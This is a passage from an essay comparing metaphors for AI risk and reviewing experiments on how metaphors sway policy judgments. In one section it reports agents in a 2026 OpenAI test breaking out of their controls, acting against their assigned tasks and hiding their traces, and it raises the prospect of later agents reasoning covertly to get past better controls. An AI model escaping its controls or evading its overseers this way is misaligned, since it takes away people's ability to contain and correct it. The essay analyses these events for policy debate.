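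*Hunting for AI metaphors* (Nerlich, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who called the nuclear weapons analogy terrible, mainly because it misleads policymakers. Biderman thought that rules modeled on those for nuclear weapons would protect technology companies from competition without stopping anyone from building powerful AI. The worry about competition is reasonable, since plutonium licensing is designed to keep newcomers out. Whether such rules would stop anyone from building powerful AI depends on whether building it requires an ingredient as scarce as plutonium.

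In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition and describes a race for technological dominance, as Common Dreams (2026) reports in an opinion piece hostile to the president. The order has the Department of Energy build a platform that uses AI to speed up scientific research. The comparison has some basis, because the department runs laboratories that the Manhattan Project founded. The comparison also reminds Congress of a time when federal money produced results in about three years.

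But the Manhattan Project also had a wartime enemy, strict secrecy, and a clear test of success. Its scientists knew they had succeeded when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, while nobody has agreed on a test that would show an AI program had finished. The American monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet nuclear test. The project began as a race against Germany, but it continued after that race was over. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left late in 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and almost everyone else stayed. A government that models its AI program on the Manhattan Project should decide in advance what news about its rival would make it slow down.

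### Scorpions and gasoline

In 1953, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, more bleakly compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other but only by risking its own life. The Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), suggests that even this comparison may be too optimistic for AI. He argues that Cold War rivals met repeatedly and settled into stable deterrence, whereas nothing about AI is stable.

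Kluth notes that people often paired the scorpion metaphor with the prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt fits better, because a scorpion that stings a peaceful one risks death and gains nothing. It has a reason to sting only if it expects the other to sting.

Kluth prefers an image he credits to Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist. Two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, because the fire would kill both. But either can provoke the other and so raise the chance of an accidental fire. If each provocation has a 2 percent chance of starting a fire, the chance of a fire reaches about 51 percent after 35 provocations.

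Schelling called the tactic a "threat that leaves something to chance", and many games of chicken work this way. Suppose two sides are quarrelling over something worth 10 to the first and 4 to the second, and a fire would do 1,000 worth of damage to each. Nobody would believe the first side's threat to start a fire over something worth 10. But it could believably run a 0.5 percent risk of fire, an expected loss of 5. The second side would face the same expected loss over something worth only 4, so it should give way.

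AI development is more like the gasoline room than like this bargaining. Companies build risky models because they want the product, and the danger is a side effect, not a way to frighten each other into concessions. Kluth is right that the gasoline room describes a shared accident better than the scorpions do, and most fears about AI in September 2026 were about accidents of that kind.

He then stretches the image to cover agents that attack other systems and help to build their successors, by imagining matches that make sparks by themselves and build new matches. Kluth acknowledges that all these Cold War images show people dealing with a technology that has no aims, and that they no longer fit if AI models become players themselves.

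Neither the bottle nor the room contains any bystanders. Kluth adds the sword of Damocles, which President Kennedy used at the United Nations in 1961 to describe a nuclear threat hanging over every person on Earth. This metaphor includes the public, but nobody holds the sword, so there is no one an audience can ask to remove it. Kluth finally suggests that the United States and China could start playing a stag hunt instead. Choosing to do so wouldn't be enough, because they would also need to change what a lone racer stands to gain or what each side can check about the other.

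### Deterrence by sabotage

The most detailed nuclear comparison is a proposal for deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to head Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

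Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a government would expect a rival with superintelligence either to dominate it or to lose control of the system. It would find both intolerable, so it would rather sabotage the rival's project than wait for it to succeed. Each government knows that the other thinks this way, so neither should make an open bid for superintelligence. The threats escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centers, and finally to strikes on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite the attacks it was meant to make irrelevant. The White House draws on the same nuclear history but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about a crash program.

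The name MAIM suggests a closer parallel with MAD than the proposal contains. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on preemption, as in the American effort against Iran's nuclear program. The difference matters to an audience because "like MAD" brings to mind two powers that frightened each other and never fought, while a working MAIM could include actual attacks on data centers.

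Critics first ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a country could approach that point in steps too small to justify a strike. For example, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart is still at zero. A foreign government would have trouble saying which point in the rise of Claude's share called for sabotage.

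Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague red lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would know if the grid went down. A vague threshold does less harm when both sides can see how close they are to it, and governments can't see how close an AI company is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its central objection, and Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* treats it as a limit on nuclear analogies in general.

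Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. But governments might get their first evidence without inspections. Large data centers give off too much heat to hide easily, and spies could exploit the security at most AI companies, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as remarkably lax. Inspectors would arrive too late if a recursion took weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja estimate that it would take months or years.

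The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a country from pursuing a project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a successful attack would take away only the program, which the country would also lose by halting it. The country may as well try to finish. Suppose a project costs 1, success is worth 20, and sabotage stops it nine times in ten. Trying is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1 on average and giving up is worth 0, so the threat doesn't deter the country. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 percent of the time to do so.

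MIRI doubts that it could. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. If an attacker spoils a training run, the developers can restart from a saved copy. An attacker could add a punishment, say a loss of 5 each time sabotage succeeded, which would make trying a bad bet in the example. But the attacker would then have to hit things other than the AI project, which raises the risk of war.

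Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a country that keeps going, because that country has to spend money on defenses and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. This is a sensible defense of a more modest proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise think deterrence could slow AI but probably not halt it for good. They add that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

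Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this doesn't matter, since the prospect of sabotage deters whoever carries it out. They are right about deterrence, but a government whose data center has burned down will still guess who did it, and may guess wrong.

The commercial uses of AI make this harder. MIRI notes that a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, so a company can approach the red line just by serving its customers. An attack on its data center would also harm those customers, and would not affect any copies of the model elsewhere.

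### Chips and uranium

Nuclear technology also has commercial uses, which inspectors have monitored for decades. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons need about 90 percent, so inspectors can measure enrichment to judge how far a country is from a bomb. AI has no comparable measure, because companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models.

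Even so, chips are the strongest part of the arms control comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues liken them to uranium because they are physical things that a government can count and keep from terrorists and criminals. MIRI wants to move the red line back to chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, where outsiders could detect a violation long before a recursion began. This partly answers Biderman, since few factories can make the best chips. But unlike the amount of uranium in a bomb, the number of chips needed to build the same model has tended to fall each year. If it keeps falling, this answer will become weaker.

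### Gorillas, sparrows and aliens

In nearly all the nuclear comparisons, people decide whether disaster happens. Comparisons with other species give AI aims and decisions of its own.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, describes a "gorilla problem". As Common Dreams retells it, the gorilla's ancestors accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans about 10 million years ago, and gorillas now depend on humans for their survival. The comparison shows well how a more capable species can ruin a weaker one through indifference, and unlike the chess comparison, it doesn't require a battle.

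The gorilla problem is much worse at showing how people got into this position. Gorillas did not design humans, test them or decide whether to create them, and nobody directed or regulated human evolution. Applied to AI, the comparison suggests that people have no part in the arrival of a superior species, when in fact companies are spending enormous sums to bring it about and governments could stop them. The comparison can therefore leave people both alarmed and resigned.

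The fable that opens philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* does include the choice to bring in another species. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide that an owl could help them and protect them from the cat, so they set off to find an owl egg. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl, and the others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough. The few who stay behind find it very difficult to study taming without an owl to practice on, and worry that the flock will return with an egg before they know how to do it. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished.

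Unlike the gorillas, the sparrows expect a benefit, can wait, and face a deadline they create themselves. But the fable has only one flock, so it gives no reason why Scronkfinkle's friends can't simply call off the search. Real developers say that if they don't build AI, a competitor will. A speaker could add a second flock, but that would make the story longer. The owl is also a predator, so the fable, like the chess argument, depends on the assumption that AI's aims would conflict with ours.

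Comparisons with aliens are mostly about preparation. In a 2014 newspaper article, Stephen Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked how people would react if a superior civilization announced that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought that nobody would simply wait. The comparison suggests that AI might think in ways we don't understand, and that rival countries would unite in response. In 1987 President Reagan told the United Nations that an alien threat would quickly make the world forget its differences. But the countries that are supposed to unite against AI are competing to build it. A company can also delay AI's arrival by canceling a training run, whereas aliens would choose their own date. And AI models, unlike aliens, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

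All three comparisons treat AI as an agent, but they differ in how much the threatened group can do beforehand. The gorillas could do nothing, humanity can only prepare for the aliens' arrival, and the sparrows can still decide not to take the owl's egg.

### Tools, electricity and "normal technology"

The tool metaphor, which tied for most common in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, has one main advantage: it keeps responsibility with people. A tool has no aims, so the person who uses it is responsible for the damage. If a saw is defective, the company that sold it can be held responsible in court.

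The comparison with electricity also shows how long it can take to put a technology to use. In American factories, electric motors drove about 5 percent of the machinery in 1899 and didn't drive more than half until around 1919. Owners gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They mean "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. They distinguish AI methods, applications and adoption, which advance on different timescales, and expect the large economic effects to take decades. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species. They argue that people can and should stay in control,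 and that this requires neither technical breakthroughs nor drastic policies. In their view, drastic policies that assume superintelligence is coming will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that they didn't mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. A participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* said that the phrase brings to mind smartphones, apps and autocorrect. Someone who hears only the original essay's title will probably conclude that AI is unimportant, although the essay puts it in the same class as electricity.

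These comparisons tend to hide that AI can act in ways nobody ordered. A saw does nothing between uses, but an AI agent chooses the steps toward the goal it is given, and some of them may surprise the person who set the goal. The comparison with electricity also makes it hard to imagine a sudden, permanent loss for everyone, because power returns even after a blackout that hits millions of people.

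The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the original essay, among them that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that AI could change society gradually and still differ in kind from earlier technologies. The distinction is useful because we can't infer from slow adoption by hospitals and banks what an agent might do inside the company testing it.

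Someone can also think that AI has so far resembled ordinary technology in its economic effects but not in its risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (May 2026) responds to a writer with this view. He considers the risks abnormal because new capabilities emerge that nobody planned, and he would let governments restrict what companies release. The essay instead recommends resilience, meaning better defenses against particular harms, but admits that governments have been reluctant to pay for them.

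### How each side explains the agent incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was hard to fit into either set of comparisons. Hundreds of agents did something that a simple tool such as a saw could not do, but they did it in a test that a company had designed, on computers that it owned.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the incidents as primarily a security problem. They argue that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also concede that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at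 hacking. Their confidence in companies was important to the original argument, because institutions can manage a technology well only if they are careful.

Many people in AI safety drew a different lesson. As Kapoor and Narayanan describe their view, the agents' willingness to break out matters more than the weak fence, because later agents will learn to reason covertly and get past better fences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has support for both accounts. The company says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

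Some skeptics went further than Kapoor and Narayanan and said that agents have no agency, so the only intention came from the prompt. Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. This is correct, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between the comparisons. Dog owners, for example, can be legally liable for a bite even though they don't fully control their dogs.

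Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their belief in continuity. The agents' behavior became widely known and provoked a fierce public reaction while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. On this view, society gets early warnings. The weakness of this argument is that nobody can count the agents that hid successfully. OpenAI took a week to trace even these clumsy agents, which suggests that more careful ones would be harder to catch.

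More evidence could move the two sides closer. If companies install the known controls and break-outs become rare, the security explanation will look right. If agents keep finding ways around good controls, the comparison with owls and aliens will deserve more weight. The second result would not entirely surprise Kapoor and Narayanan, who say that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and will stay possible only with enough investment.

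The two sides already agree that recursive self-improvement is a danger point. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal technology framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the continuity with the past. He has also written that fully automated recursive self-improvement could end human control and is a better target for regulation than computing power. Hendrycks chose almost the same threshold for sabotage. Someone who thinks AI is like electricity and someone who thinks it is like a weapon could therefore support the same rule, though they would expect very different consequences if someone broke it.

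### The metaphors side by side

The table applies the six questions to each of these comparisons and, in the last row, to AI development. The metaphors that treat AI as a player leave out the rivalry among its builders, and those that include the rivalry mostly treat AI as a prize, a weapon or a hazard.

| Metaphor | Players | Options | Payoffs | Information | Timing | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
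| Arms race | Hostile states | Build more or less | Both pay, and both can lose a war | Weapons partly visible, intentions hidden | No end | Treaties |
| Race to a finish line | Runners | Speed up, slow down, drop out | One wins, the rest miss the prize | Everyone sees who is ahead | Ends when someone arrives | Agreeing to slow down is cheating |
| Chess between states | Two governments | Legal moves | One side's gain is the other's loss | Complete | Turns and a clear end | A draw |
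| Chess against a superhuman AI | Humanity and one AI | Legal moves | Humanity loses | Complete, but only the engine can use it fully | Turns and a clear end | The engine has no need of one |
| Manhattan Project | One government and its enemy | Spend more, hurry | The first gets the weapon | Secret | Ends with a successful test | None with the enemy |
| Scorpions in a bottle | Two scorpions | Sting or wait | Both can die | Each sees the other | No end | None, only fear |
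| Room full of gasoline | Two enemies | Provoke or calm down | Both can burn | Nobody knows which spark will catch | Any moment | Both could put down their matches |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rival states | Build, spy, sabotage | Both can lose | Each must see the other's projects | Before a project succeeds | Inspections, backed by threats |
| Nuclear arms control | States and inspectors | Build, limit, inspect | Both gain from limits | Whatever inspectors can count | Continuous | Treaties |
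| Gorillas | An old species and a new one | None for the gorillas | The gorillas may lose everything | The gorillas don't understand the threat | Slow, with no decision point | None |
| Sparrows and the owl | One flock and an owl | Fetch the egg, wait, study taming | A helper or a predator | Nobody knows how to tame an owl | Before the egg hatches | The flock could agree to wait |
| Aliens | Humanity and the newcomers | Prepare | Depend on the aliens' aims | Aims unknown | The aliens set the date | People could unite |
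| Electricity and tools | Sellers, users, regulators | Adopt, regulate, switch off | Wide gains, limited accidents | Engineers can measure the hazards | Decades | Laws and safety standards |
| AI development | Companies, governments, perhaps AI systems | Race, pace, share safety research, make rules | A lead may be valuable, and everyone can lose | Unreleased models and intentions hidden | Disputed | Possible, but hard to check |

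## What experiments show about metaphors and judgment

A metaphor that suggests the wrong players or payoffs does little harm unless it changes what people think should be done. Researchers have tested whether metaphors change these opinions, mostly on crime, climate change and disease. They usually give randomly assigned groups the same short text with different metaphors, then ask what should happen next. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the metaphor is probably the cause.

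### The beast and the virus

The best-known of these experiments is reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). The researchers first asked 28 people how a city should deal with a real virus or a real wild beast. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, and everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then cage or kill it. The researchers therefore knew what responses a virus and a beast each suggested before they used them as metaphors.

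In the first experiment, 485 students read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise in murders from 330 to over 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime. Coders who didn't know which version a student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Enforcement made up 74 percent of the answers after the beast version and 56 percent after the virus version.

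Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran variations of the experiment with online participants. The last two columns give the percentage who chose enforcement or, in Experiments 4 and 5, chose to investigate the police or prisons before deciding what to do.

| Experiment | Answers counted | How "beast" or "virus" appeared | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | Several phrases in the text | 74% | 56% |
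| 2 | 246 | One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 220 | In a separate word task before the text | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | 178 | One word in the first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 172 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

Experiment 3 suggests that the word "beast" has to describe crime to have an effect, and that merely having beasts in mind isn't enough. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude from Experiment 5 that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what comes after it. For example, the text said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which means something different if a beast is attacking than if a virus is spreading. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment was small, and its result is compatible with a true difference of up to about 9 points in the expected direction.

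Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them. When asked which part of the report mattered most, between 3 and 15 percent named the metaphor, and most of the others named the statistics, which were the same for everyone. Asking people whether a metaphor swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out. Many participants had probably noticed the metaphor, though. In later versions of the experiment, 65 percent could recall the word or a close synonym after answering, and they were no more likely to answer in line with it than those who had forgotten it.

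The most quoted finding was that the metaphor affected people's answers more than their politics did. In Experiments 2 and 4, the metaphor changed the share of enforcement answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only about 8. The 18-to-22-point figures come from after the researchers used a follow-up question to reclassify answers that asked only for more police. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reported that the metaphors still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies rather than proposing their own.

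### A failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no version without a metaphor, so a difference between people who read "beast" and people who read "virus" could come from either word or both. They also noticed that the rest of the text contained metaphors, such as a city that was "in good shape" and then "succumbed". They therefore wrote six versions, in which crime was a beast, a virus or a problem, and the sentences that followed either kept the supporting metaphors or replaced them with plainer words.

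Four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. Each participant read a text that used the word "problem", "virus" or "beast", and ranked five policies. The metaphor made no detectable difference in any experiment, whether or not the text included words that supported it. In the largest experiment, 56 percent of those who read "problem" put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55 percent for "virus" and 53 percent for "beast".

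Reading the report changed people's minds, whatever its wording. In the first two experiments, Steen and colleagues also asked for people's preferences before they read it. On a scale from 0 (both top choices are reforms) to 2 (both are enforcement), the American average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 afterward. Some of this rise may have come from asking the same question twice, since people may think they are supposed to change their answer. But reading an alarming report probably affects people's preferences more than the noun in its first sentence does.

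Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that both teams had wrongly counted one of the five policies, neighborhood watch programs and community outreach, as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 people gave this policy an average rating of 59 in 2011, and 242 people gave it an average of 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that news about race and policing had changed what Americans thought of the policy.

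Moving this one policy reverses the result. In the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, 350 people read the original text with either the beast or the virus. Under the old categories, beast readers were 6 points less likely than virus readers to put enforcement first. When the same answers are sorted into the new categories, beast readers were 5 points more likely to do so.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined these answers with 526 new ones. Under the new categories, 34.0 percent of people who read the beast version and 29.6 percent of those who read the virus version chose enforcement. The evidence is too weak to call this effect reliable, as they do. If the metaphor did nothing, a simple comparison would still show a gap at least this large about 16 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. The effect met that threshold only in a statistical model that also included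 age, sex and party. An algorithm chose that model by trying many combinations, which tends to make results look firmer than they are. The model also lets the effect differ by sex, so the significant estimate applies only to women. The estimate for men is almost exactly zero, though this difference between the sexes may be due to chance.

The uncategorized choices are better evidence that the metaphor had an effect. Neighborhood watch was the first choice of 32 percent of virus readers and 20 percent of beast readers, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Yet virus readers were somewhat less likely to choose welfare programs and jobs, one of the clearest examples of reform (18 percent against 24). This gap could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that "virus" makes people favor reform in general.

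Thibodeau and Boroditsky then removed the ambiguous policy and gave 521 people a choice between street patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 percent of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor. They report this result as significant because more than half of all participants chose the policy that matched their metaphor. In a direct comparison of the two percentages, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8 times in 100.

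They also reject "problem" as a neutral baseline. On a 101-point severity scale, 248 people rated "crime is a problem" at 58, "beast" at 80 and "virus" at 78. "Problem" was also a much more ordinary way to describe crime. Comparing "beast" with "problem" therefore can't isolate the effect of metaphor. This matters more to a psychologist than to a speechwriter, who has to choose between a metaphor and the plain word and wants to know the overall difference in their effects. Steen and colleagues found no such difference.

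A German replication was similarly inconclusive. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) used the first Addison text with 115 participants, mostly students, and describe the result as a successful replication. But the difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. They also excluded the 26 percent of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

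Together, these studies make it likely that two metaphors with opposite implications can lead people to different answers, but with a gap of perhaps 5 to 8 points rather than 18. Famous early experiments often overstate an effect, because a striking result is part of what made them famous. The comparison with politics also reversed in the 2015 paper, where the metaphor shifted answers by 5 to 7 points, while Republicans differed from other people by 10 to 20. There is still no good evidence that either metaphor shifts answers more than a plain statement does.

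### Averages over many experiments

In experiments, metaphorical messages have been slightly more persuasive on average than literal ones. In 2002 the communication researchers Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis and found an advantage for metaphor, with a correlation (*r*) of 0.07. An *r* of 0 would mean the wording made no difference, and 1 would mean it determined the answer completely. An update by Stacy Van Stee in 2018 also found a small advantage.

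If half of all participants end up agreeing with the message, agreement is about 50 + 50*r* percent in the metaphor group and 50 − 50*r* percent in the literal group. An *r* of 0.07 gives 53.5 and 46.5 percent, a difference of 7 points. The same *r* gives a smaller difference when opinion is lopsided, about 4 points if only a tenth of participants agree overall.

A difference of seven points could decide a close referendum, but it is an average across different topics, audiences and questions, so any single metaphor may do more or less. The average would be the same if half the metaphors moved people by 14 points and the other half had no effect. Sopory and Dillard found a far higher correlation, 0.42, for metaphors that were new to the audience, came early in the message, stood alone and described a familiar subject. That would mean a difference of 42 points. Few experiments are likely to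 have met all four conditions, so the figure is better treated as a hint about what helps than as a forecast.

Sopory and Dillard's averages compare metaphor with literal language, while Thibodeau and Boroditsky's crime experiments compared one metaphor with another. Someone choosing between "race" and "slope" needs the second kind of evidence. For politics, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) separates experiments on metaphorical words from experiments on metaphorical concepts, which an overall average combines. For example, a text can use a single word from war, or it can describe an entire policy in terms of enemies, recruits and victory.

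### War and race against climate change

Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) tested two metaphors that people also use for AI, war and race, in an experiment on climate change. For *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, they wrote a short article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war, a race or an issue. They also varied whether the goals lay in the near or distant future. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans took part online.

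People who read the war version saw more urgency and risk than those who read the race version, and said they were more willing to change their behavior to save energy. The time horizon didn't change this. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so the race metaphor may have been slightly less effective than no metaphor.

The result doesn't transfer easily to an AI race. In a race against climate change, everyone is on the same side against a physical process. In an AI race, the opponents are other companies and countries, and running faster may add to the danger. So while the word "race" in a climate article encourages more of the recommended action, in an AI article it may encourage less.

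The articles differed in more than their metaphors. The plain article mentioned the "use of natural resources" and an "important issue", while the war article mentioned the "destruction" of those resources and a "deadly battle". Some of the extra urgency may have come from these stronger claims, which a writer could make without mentioning war.

In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) adapted the war and plain articles for 63 liberal Democrats and 63 conservative Republicans. They measured support for climate action on a scale from 7 to 42, before and after participants read their article. Average support rose from 28.9 to 29.6 among those who read the war article and fell from 29.4 to 29.2 among those who read the plain one. The rise was statistically significant for the war group as a whole and for its Democrats, but not for its Republicans.

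This shift is small, since the two groups' changes differed by less than 1 point on a scale that spans 35. Gaele and colleagues also report that the war article frightened people, especially Republicans. Fear rose significantly among its readers, but afterwards they were not significantly more afraid than readers of the plain article. The adapted articles were even less alike than the originals, because the researchers added exclamation marks and an "enemy" to the war version and removed a deadline from the plain one. The experiment therefore compared an alarming war article with a calm report, and the difference in their effects was still small.

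### War against disease

War metaphors can also discourage some kinds of action. In 2015 the psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested descriptions of cancer as an enemy. People who read them were less willing to limit behaviors that raise cancer risk, such as drinking alcohol, and no more willing to take active steps to prevent it. Hauser and Schwarz proposed that people associate fighting an enemy with attacking it, not with giving something up. In a 2020 paper, they reported that battle metaphors made cancer treatment seem harder and made people more fatalistic about prevention, without making them more vigilant.

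Slowing AI development is also a form of holding back. If the cancer results carried over to AI, a speaker who described AI as an enemy to defeat could raise alarm while weakening support for a slowdown. An audience that wants to fight may prefer a large program to build defensive AI.

Governments often described COVID-19 as a war too. *The influence of metaphorical framing on emotions and reasoning*, an experimental paper on the pandemic, concludes that metaphors had an effect "in some ways only". By the time researchers could run such experiments, most people had already heard a lot about the disease and lived under pandemic rules, so there was less for a metaphor to explain.

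Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018) review several cases in *War metaphors in public discourse* and advise against general verdicts on war metaphors, because their effects depend on context. The climate and cancer results illustrate this, since a call to cut emissions can sound like a call to join an army, while advice to drink less does not.

All of this evidence is about what people say. The crime experiments asked what an invented city should do, and the climate experiments asked about support and willingness. A reader can express support for a smaller carbon footprint and still drive as much as before. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* describes a bolder claim in the tradition of Lakoff and Johnson, that metaphors also guide behavior, which these experiments did not test.

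### What makes the effect larger or smaller

A metaphor should guide people more when it is apt, meaning that the structure of its source fits the target. It also helps if the source suggests only one response. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which crime policy went with which metaphor, they agreed more about crime as a beast than about crime as a virus. This may be because people talk about fighting viruses as well as preventing them. "Race" has a similar weakness, since it can suggest either an arms race or a race to a finish line.

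Writers sometimes turn a metaphor into a simile to soften it. Christmann and Göhring tested this by telling half their participants that crime *is* a beast or virus and the other half that it is *like* one. Overall, the change in wording made no difference to the answers. The beast and virus groups did answer differently when they read metaphors but not when they read similes, but with fewer than 30 people per version, this is very weak evidence that similes influence people less.

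The evidence is mixed on whether an extended metaphor works better than a single word. Two Addison experiments, one with an extended metaphor and one with a single word, produced almost the same gap (18 and 17 points). Steen and colleagues found that supporting metaphors sometimes helped people remember the beast or the virus but did not change their policy choices. Sopory and Dillard's best results came from metaphors that stood alone. An extended metaphor gives readers more of the source's structure, but also more chances to notice where the comparison doesn't fit.

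Findings about prior knowledge also conflict. Steen and colleagues cite some studies in which frames worked best on people who knew little about politics, and others in which people needed some knowledge for a frame to affect them. They also suggest that crime may be too familiar for a metaphor to add anything, whereas Sopory and Dillard found that familiar subjects helped. These results could be consistent if people need to know enough about a subject to understand the metaphor, but not so much that they have made up their minds. Many people may be in that position with AI, though experiments on crime can't establish this.

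A metaphor's effect can depend on the reader's politics. In the 2011 experiments, 63 percent of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor, compared with 49 percent of those from Republicans, which is what chance would produce. Only 85 Republicans took part in those two experiments, however. In the climate study by Gaele and colleagues, the Democrats who responded to the metaphor already strongly favored climate action. The same paper describes unpublished experiments in which liberals and conservatives both enjoyed articles built on other climate metaphors, but only the liberals became more supportive. Metaphors may be better at encouraging people who already agree than at persuading opponents, and an average over everyone would hide this difference.

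Some metaphors are so extreme that audiences reject them. In 2021 the linguist Christopher Hart tested texts that compared immigrants to animals or to an invading army, and found signs that readers resisted the comparisons. Experiments may often miss such reactions. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that the metaphors used in experiments were typically less negative and extreme than those discussed by analysts of real political language. So we can't assume that "suicide race" is more persuasive than "race". It may convince some readers but make others think the speaker is exaggerating.

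### Competition, decay and years of use

In nearly all these experiments, participants read one message with no reply and answered questions within minutes, whereas in public debate people often hear both sides. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effect of hearing both sides, using arguments (emphasis frames) rather than metaphors, on subjects such as limits on urban growth. Strong arguments for and against tended to cancel out, leaving participants near the position their own values favored. Repeating a weak argument did little, and a weak argument could backfire when people heard it alongside a strong opposing one.

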